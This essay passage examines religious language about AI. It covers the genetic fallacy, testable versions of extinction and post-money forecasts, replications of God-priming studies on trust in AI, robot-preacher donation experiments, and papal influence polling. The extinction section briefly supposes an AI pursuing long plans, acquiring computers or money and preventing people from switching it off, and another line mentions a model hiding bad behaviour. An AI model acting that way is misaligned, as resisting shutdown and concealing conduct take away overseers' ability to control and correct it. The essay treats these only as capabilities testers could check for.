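People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge whether a belief is true by its origins. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists, including the astronomer Fred Hoyle, disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from a hot early universe, and most of the doubters accepted the theory. Neither the theory's resemblance to a creation story nor Lemaître's faith had ever been evidence of whether it was true.

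The eugenic ancestry that Gebru and Torres trace for AGI is a good reason to look for surviving prejudice in AI systems, for example by comparing error rates between groups of people, but it cannot show whether AGI is possible or dangerous. Researchers now measure racial discrimination with correlation and regression, statistical methods developed by Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who were both committed eugenicists. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* recounts that Gebru and Torres coined their acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, and that origin does not count against them either.

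The origin of a belief matters when you are relying on someone's word. Suppose evidence you have checked yourself leads you to put the chance of some disaster at 10 per cent. You then learn that fifty experts expect it, and you raise your estimate to 30 per cent. Later you discover that their institute fires anyone who disagrees, so they would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real. You should go back to 10 per cent, because the discovery removes the experts' support without giving you evidence against the disaster. Many people who call a forecast a religion lower their estimate to zero instead.

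### What the comparison can show

A critic who calls a group a cult may have noticed a real fault in how the group forms its beliefs. Naming that fault is better because others can then check for it.

Members may defer too much to a leader. An outsider can ask them which important questions they think the leader gets wrong, and whether they have said so in public. If the leader changes position without offering new evidence and most of the group follows within a few weeks, members are probably relying on the leader's opinion when they should be relying on evidence.

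A group may also hold a belief that no evidence could count against. The simplest check is to ask its members beforehand what would change their minds, and write down the answer. Fear of nuclear war led to several arms treaties in the 1960s and 1970s, but not to a world state. Thiel could say whether he counts this against his theory. Some people who warn about AI have a similar problem. A researcher who treats a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something needs to describe a test that could distinguish hiding from honesty.

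Evidence of pressure on dissenters includes who gets dismissed, who loses funding and what former members say. One frequently cited case comes from LessWrong, the rationalist website that Yudkowsky founded. A user called Roko imagined a future AI that would torture people who had known it was possible but had failed to help create it. Epstein calls this "AI hell" and recounts that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, saying that it had caused readers psychological damage. The ban shows that one man could stop discussion of a subject on the site. It is weaker evidence that he was protecting a doctrine, because it silenced both people who believed the story and people who thought it absurd. A better test would be how the site treated users who argued that AI was not dangerous.

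Secular groups can have these three faults too. A physics department where nobody dares contradict the professor has two of them, and many congregations regularly argue with their clergy. If a group has all three, that is a reason to discount its testimony, but its claims would still need checking against other evidence.

### Extinction by 2030 and the end of money by 2036

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a statement that Solnit quotes, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two months later Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, discussed Elon Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036". Both claims sound apocalyptic, but that doesn't show whether either is true.

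Coxon makes one claim about his colleagues and repeats another about the world. He was in a good position to know what his colleagues said, and an anonymous survey of staff could confirm it. He quit and accused both employers of irresponsibility, so it is odd to explain his warning as a publicity stunt, as some people did. He also said that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. We have only his word for this, but if it is true, any pressure on them is to understate their fears.

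The builders' fear is only modest evidence that AI could kill everyone by 2030. "Could" doesn't specify a probability, so the claim wouldn't be disproved if everyone were still alive at the end of 2030. Nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true, so useful evidence has to come earlier. To kill everyone, a system would presumably have to pursue a plan for a long time without human help, obtain computers or money, and keep people from switching it off. Testers can look for each of these abilities. Someone who holds Coxon's view should be willing to say which results by 2028, for instance, would make extinction by 2030 seem much less likely.

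Musk gives a date but does not say what it would mean for money not to matter. A testable version might be that, in 2036, most adults in rich countries can get food, housing and medical care without paying. The first sign should appear well before then, as a steep fall in the share of income that families spend on those things.

Kahn admits to initially taking Musk's prediction seriously because Musk is the richest man in the world and knows the leading AI laboratories. This deference was misplaced, since access to a laboratory does not make anyone an authority on prices. Kahn then decided that Musk was offering a religious vision rather than an economic forecast. This goes too far the other way, because a vision of plenty can also be a forecast, and its economic claims still need to be addressed.

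The economic objection to Musk's prediction is strong. Even if machines made nearly all goods for almost nothing, there would still be only so many houses by the sea and seats at a popular concert. People would need some way to decide who gets them, and money is the usual one. Comfortable people already spend a lot on such things, which weakens the reply Musk could make that hardly anyone will care about them once everybody is comfortable. SpaceX's investors also seem to expect money to matter, since they value the company at more than $2 trillion.

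## What experiments and surveys show about audiences

People who use religious language about AI and those who criticize it mostly assume that it influences audiences. The best test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive either a religious or a non-religious version of a message. Surveys alone are weaker evidence because people who already agree with a pope may also be more likely to notice what he says. Most experiments on religion and AI test related questions, such as whether people take more advice from machines after thinking about God.

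### Reminders of God and advice from machines

People usually prefer a human's recommendation to a program's. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported that this preference weakens when people think about God. They ran eight experiments with 2,462 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. In one experiment, some participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in the waiting room of a dental clinic heard either religious or secular music. Across the experiments, the choices included entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures.

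Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how often humans are wrong. They then rely less on human advisers, which makes AI more appealing by comparison. The researchers also tested whether people trust AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for that. So even if the main result is right, it doesn't show that people trust a machine more when somebody describes it as a god.

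The effect was not large enough to make people prefer AI. In *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, marketing professor Keisha Cutright estimated that the choice between human and machine moved "closer to 50/50 in many situations". She advised businesses that sell AI recommendations to consider "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind", including cues associated with God, which is advice few academics have given AI companies so directly.

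The advice looks premature. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures, and found almost no effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.03 is roughly equivalent to 51.5 people in 100 choosing the AI after a reminder of God and 48.5 in 100 without one. None of the five results was statistically different from zero.

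Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they cannot tell why the published effects failed to reappear. The original researchers, Karataş and Cutright (2024), responded in *Reply to Moore et al*, whose title suggests that the results may have depended on whether participants really did the God task and what they already thought of AI. Either could matter, but a company can't control them, so an effect that depends on both would be of little use to it.

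The original paper also contains data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisers, programs that manage investments. These data fit the theory, but religious and less religious investors differ in many other ways that might explain the pattern. Reminders of God may also be unreliable as an experimental method. An earlier paper had reported nine studies, all statistically significant, in which such reminders made people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of those studies with 1,104 people and found the effect in neither.

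Surveys have found conflicting links between religiosity and attitudes to AI. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, reports American studies with 695 participants in which more religious people were more open to moral advice from AI. The proposed explanation is that religion teaches humility and a willingness to take wisdom from many sources. *God or the machine* (2026) reports surveys in Chile and the United States in which more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. In the American survey of 411 religious respondents, the researchers examined the belief that humans are created in God's image and dislike of "playing God" as possible reasons.

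Both sets of results could be right. Someone can think that AI threatens humanity and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother. But all of these results are correlations, and neither group of researchers gave people a religious description of AI to measure its effect.

### Machines in the pulpit

Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto more than 400 years old, has a robot preacher called Mindar, which looks like the deity of mercy and delivers a 25-minute sermon with special effects. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues suspected that a religious setting would not give such a machine much authority. They draw on a theory that religious leaders persuade people partly by making sacrifices that would make little sense if they did not believe, such as fasting or remaining celibate. A robot cannot show belief in this way because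 it has nothing to give up.

The researchers surveyed visitors as they left the building where the robot Mindar preached or the one next door, where a human did. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and invited them to give some of it to the temple. The analysis included 398 people. Of those who had heard the human, 80 per cent gave something, compared with 68 per cent of those who had heard the robot. Visitors also rated the human preacher as more credible, by 3.51 to 3.12 on a five-point scale.

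This study did not randomly assign listeners to the two preachers, and the audiences differed. Only 39 per cent of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the human preacher's. The sermons also differed. The gap in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

Their second study, in a Taoist temple in Singapore, was much better controlled. A robot delivered a short sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* on some days and a human delivered the same words on others, with the days assigned at random. The 239 visitors each received five Singapore dollars. The researchers estimated that those who heard the robot gave the temple about 27 per cent less than those who heard the human. They were also less willing to hand out flyers and slightly less willing to pass on the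 sermon, though this last difference was barely statistically significant.

The main weakness is that the researchers randomised days, not people. The study lasted two weeks, so they had at most 14 days to assign, and anything unusual on two or three of the robot days could have affected dozens of visitors at once. The analysis treats every visitor as separately assigned, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

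For the third study, Jackson and colleagues recruited American Christians online and kept 274 for the analysis. All read the same sermon, written by one of the researchers, but half believed an AI program was the author. Those readers expected to feel less religious commitment if they heard it in church, scoring 5.41 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.41 for the others. This is weaker evidence than donations because participants only imagined their reactions.

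Some of the credibility gap comes from the questions used to measure it. One item was about whether the preacher believed the message, and a machine will score badly on that however well it preaches. This objection doesn't apply to the results on donations and flyers. A more serious limit is that the researchers finished before ChatGPT came out, and people who now talk to fluent chatbots every day might react differently.

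In Singapore, visitors on robot days also rated the temple itself as less credible, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, and this accounted for much of the fall in donations. So a religious body may lose standing by associating itself with a machine, although most writers on legitimacy by association assume that the machine or its maker will gain. But putting a robot in the preacher's place is a much stronger association than inviting an engineer to a book launch, and nobody has measured what the Vatican gained or lost by having Christopher Olah on its stage.

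AI might also weaken religion even when it isn't used in religious settings. In an experiment reported in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI had less religious conviction afterward. The researchers were testing for a temporary change, and reading three passages is very different from living with the technology.

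### "Blessed by the algorithm"

People also talk about AI in religious terms without any company or church prompting them. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected every tweet she could find that used that phrase between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. Some came from people whose videos had suddenly found an audience, or who liked the music a website had recommended. Other users praised "algorithm gods", complained of not being blessed, or thought a rival had made a deal with the devil.

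The most popular of these tweets came from Keith Coleman, a Twitter vice-president, who in March 2018 quoted a Lyft driver as saying "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." The driver's income depended on a program that assigned jobs by rules the driver couldn't see. Singler suggests that such hidden rules may make an algorithm seem to have a will of its own, an idea close to enchanted determinism.

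Singler found only 181 tweets in five years, a tiny number for Twitter, and she says the phrase is not common. Many of the tweets are jokes. They show that religious words come easily to people who depend on a system they do not understand. They don't establish whether saying "blessed" makes anyone more accepting of the system, and a driver who jokes about blessings may still join a strike. Singler writes that tracing any effect on how people talk would require a much larger offline study.

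### When a pope wrote about the climate

The best evidence on whether a pope can change public opinion on a technical subject comes from *Laudato Si'*, the June 2015 encyclical in which Pope Francis called for action on climate change as a moral duty. Several American teams surveyed people before and after its release.

Their results seem to conflict. In a study led by the communication researcher Nan Li, interviewers telephoned 1,381 people in the week before the release of the Pope's encyclical on climate change and another 1,374 two weeks after it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change*. Li's team found no broad rise in concern, but they did find a wider political gap among people who had heard of the encyclical. Liberals who knew about it were more worried about the climate than other liberals, while conservatives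 who knew about it were less worried than other conservatives. Catholics followed the same pattern.

There is little evidence that the pope's encyclical drove people apart. The differences were small, and people with strong opinions about climate change are more likely to follow news about it. Li's team interviewed 602 people both before and after the release, and the 175 who learned of the encyclical in between did not become significantly more polarised about the climate.

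A second team, from Yale and George Mason universities, found a larger change, which it named after Pope Francis. For *The Francis Effect* (2015), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, Edward Maibach and colleagues surveyed the same people (905, according to Commonweal) in spring and again in October. The share who said global warming was happening rose from 62 to 66 per cent overall and from 64 to 74 per cent among Catholics, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. The share of Catholics who were certain of it rose from 31 to 44 per cent, Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015) reports.

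Researchers asked the same people twice, so the rise can't be explained by the October sample containing more worried people. But the study had no comparison group that the pope's message could not have reached, so other events between spring and October could have contributed. The number of Catholics was also modest. If they made up about a fifth of the panel, as they do of the country, there were roughly 180 of them, and a ten-point rise means a net change of about 18 people.

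Timing probably explains part of the teams' disagreement. Li's interviewers had finished by early July. Francis visited the United States in September and spoke about the environment at the United Nations, so by October Americans had heard far more from him, including in person.

Some surveys asked people whether the pope had affected them. In George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change American Mind October 2015* (2015), 20 per cent of Catholics and 5 per cent of other Americans said his position had influenced their views. The National Catholic Reporter described another survey in which 15 per cent of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced of global warming and 3 per cent said it had made them less convinced, with identical figures for Catholics. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some may have named the pope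 as a polite way of endorsing a view they already held.

### Why most people did not move

Only 29 per cent of the Americans whom Li's team interviewed after the release had heard of the encyclical. NORC's *New survey on Americans’ views on papal encyclical on climate change* quotes the Yale researcher Anthony Leiserowitz as saying that fewer than two in five churchgoing Catholics heard about it from their priest in the first month.

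Most people who did hear the encyclical's message already had opinions about the climate, which Americans had argued over for decades, largely along party lines. Among people interviewed both before and after the encyclical, earlier views were by far the best predictor of later ones.

Conservative Catholics faced a particular difficulty because their party leaned away from Pope Francis's position on climate change. Changing their own view would have put them at odds with friends, politicians and favourite broadcasters, so it was easier to decide that Francis was not an authority on the subject. Li's team found that conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical rated him as less credible on climate change than those who had not, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him as more credible. A later analysis described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) similarly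 concluded that people accepted or rejected the encyclical's message according to how credible they thought Francis was.

Asking whether a pope knows about the atmosphere is reasonable, and it is one of the critical questions in Walton's account of expert opinion. But liberals and conservatives both asked it selectively. A liberal who finds the pope credible on carbon dioxide but not on abortion is doing the same thing as a conservative who makes the opposite choice. A religious leader's moral authority therefore seems to be partly a result of people agreeing with the leader, as well as a cause of it.

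### Five people in 100

Only an experiment can separate the pope's effect from that of other news. In May 2016, a team led by Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University surveyed 1,212 American adults online. Half first saw a photograph of Pope Francis and said how familiar they were with his views on climate change. Jacobs gives the percentages in *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*.

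Among Americans who saw no photograph of the pope, 46% called climate change a moral issue, compared with 51% of those who saw one. The photograph therefore changed the answers of about five people in 100.

| People in 100 who agreed | No reminder of the pope | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a moral issue (everyone) | 46 | 51 |
| Climate change is a moral issue (Republicans) | 30 | 39 |
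| I feel responsible for contributing to it (everyone) | 48 | 52 |
| I feel responsible for contributing to it (Democrats) | 56 | 64 |
| I feel responsible for contributing to it (Republicans) | 36 | 36 |

Schuldt's team concluded that the reminder had a real effect, but a simple calculation from these figures leaves that uncertain. With about 600 people in each group, the five-point difference has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to about eleven people in 100. The figures for each party are even less certain because they are based on fewer people.

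The headline of Jacobs's article calls the effects lasting, but the participants answered right after seeing the photograph. The test took place eleven months after the encyclical, and the photograph had a stronger effect on people who already knew the pope's views, so it seems to have reminded them of his message more than it persuaded them.

The share of Republicans who accepted that climate change was a moral question was nine percentage points higher, but the share who felt responsible for it was no higher. This would make sense if a pope can persuade people that a subject is moral but has much less power to tell them what follows from that. A legislator seeking votes for a particular bill would need the second kind of influence.

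### Polls after *Magnifica Humanitas*

Nobody has yet published a comparable before-and-after study of Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The closest evidence is an Economist/YouGov poll taken from 29 May to 1 June 2026, a few days after the launch. Sixty-five per cent of Americans polled said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 61 per cent agreed with a view of Leo's about how AI can be used, according to the Catholic Review.

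Those are large majorities, but they do not show that Leo created them. To find out what his name added, pollsters would have to put the same statement to a second group without mentioning him. Surveys from before Leo signed the encyclical suggest that much of the agreement already existed. Jason Husser, who directs the Elon University Poll, told the Herald-Star (2026) that in April far more people in North Carolina opposed new data centres than supported them, and that many wanted schools to limit the use of AI.

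A March survey of 1,500 Americans by ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, gives a similar impression. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) says that many Catholics "already share" the pope's conviction that AI should serve people and not replace them. About 315 of the respondents (21 per cent) were Catholic. The other main result the company announced was that Catholics welcome AI as a tool for ministry, which it has an interest in finding. But if Catholics did hold these views in March, the encyclical cannot have caused them.

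*Poll finds pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical* (National Catholic Reporter, 2026) reports that in the YouGov poll, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of Pope Leo exceeded the share with an unfavourable one by 37 points, while President Trump's net rating was minus 17. These ratings don't show whether Americans trust Leo on AI, since they may like him because he is American or because he is not a politician. The poll also doesn't compare how much people trust churches and AI companies to give advice about AI, which would be the most useful comparison.

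The climate results may not carry over to AI. In 2015, conservatives who wanted to reject the pope's message could rely on their party's existing position. In 2026, Republican JD Vance and Democrat Ro Khanna both praised the encyclical, so conservatives had less of a party position to rely on. That could change if Americans come to see Leo mainly as Trump's opponent, because Republicans would then have the same reason to discount him on AI that they had to discount Francis on the climate.

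### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have described an AI company in religious words to one group and in plain words to another, then measured each group's support for it. The studies that reminded people of God did not involve an AI company. The robot preacher studies looked at machines doing a religious job, and the papal studies concern a critic's influence on another subject. *God(bots) and Authority* (Davis, Cotter and colleagues, 2025) comes close, but it examines how developers of religious chatbots try to make them seem trustworthy, not whether users are convinced.

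Testing how audiences respond to religious language about AI would not be difficult. Myrick and Comfort's *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change* used a suitable design, in which 415 people read news stories that either included Pope Francis or left him out. For AI, one group might read that a company "trains a model on human writing and tests how it behaves", and a second that it "brings a new creature to life from human words". A third group should read a grand but secular claim, such as "the most important invention in history", to separate the effect of religious language from the effect of grand claims. A fourth could read the plain version with an added sentence about the bishops and rabbis the company consults.

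All four groups would then say whether they trusted the company's safety claims and whether the government should let it build a more powerful model. The researchers could also give participants a few dollars, as Jackson and colleagues did, and see how much they invest.

The experiment would have to be large. If religious wording moves opinion as much as the pope's photograph did, from 46 per cent to 51 per cent, each group would need about 1,560 people to give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Four groups would need more than 6,200 people, about five times as many as Schuldt's team had. The researchers would also have to report results for believers and non-believers separately. If "a new creature" made ten in 100 Christians more hostile to the company and ten in 100 atheists more impressed by it, the average effect could be zero even though the wording had affected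 both groups.
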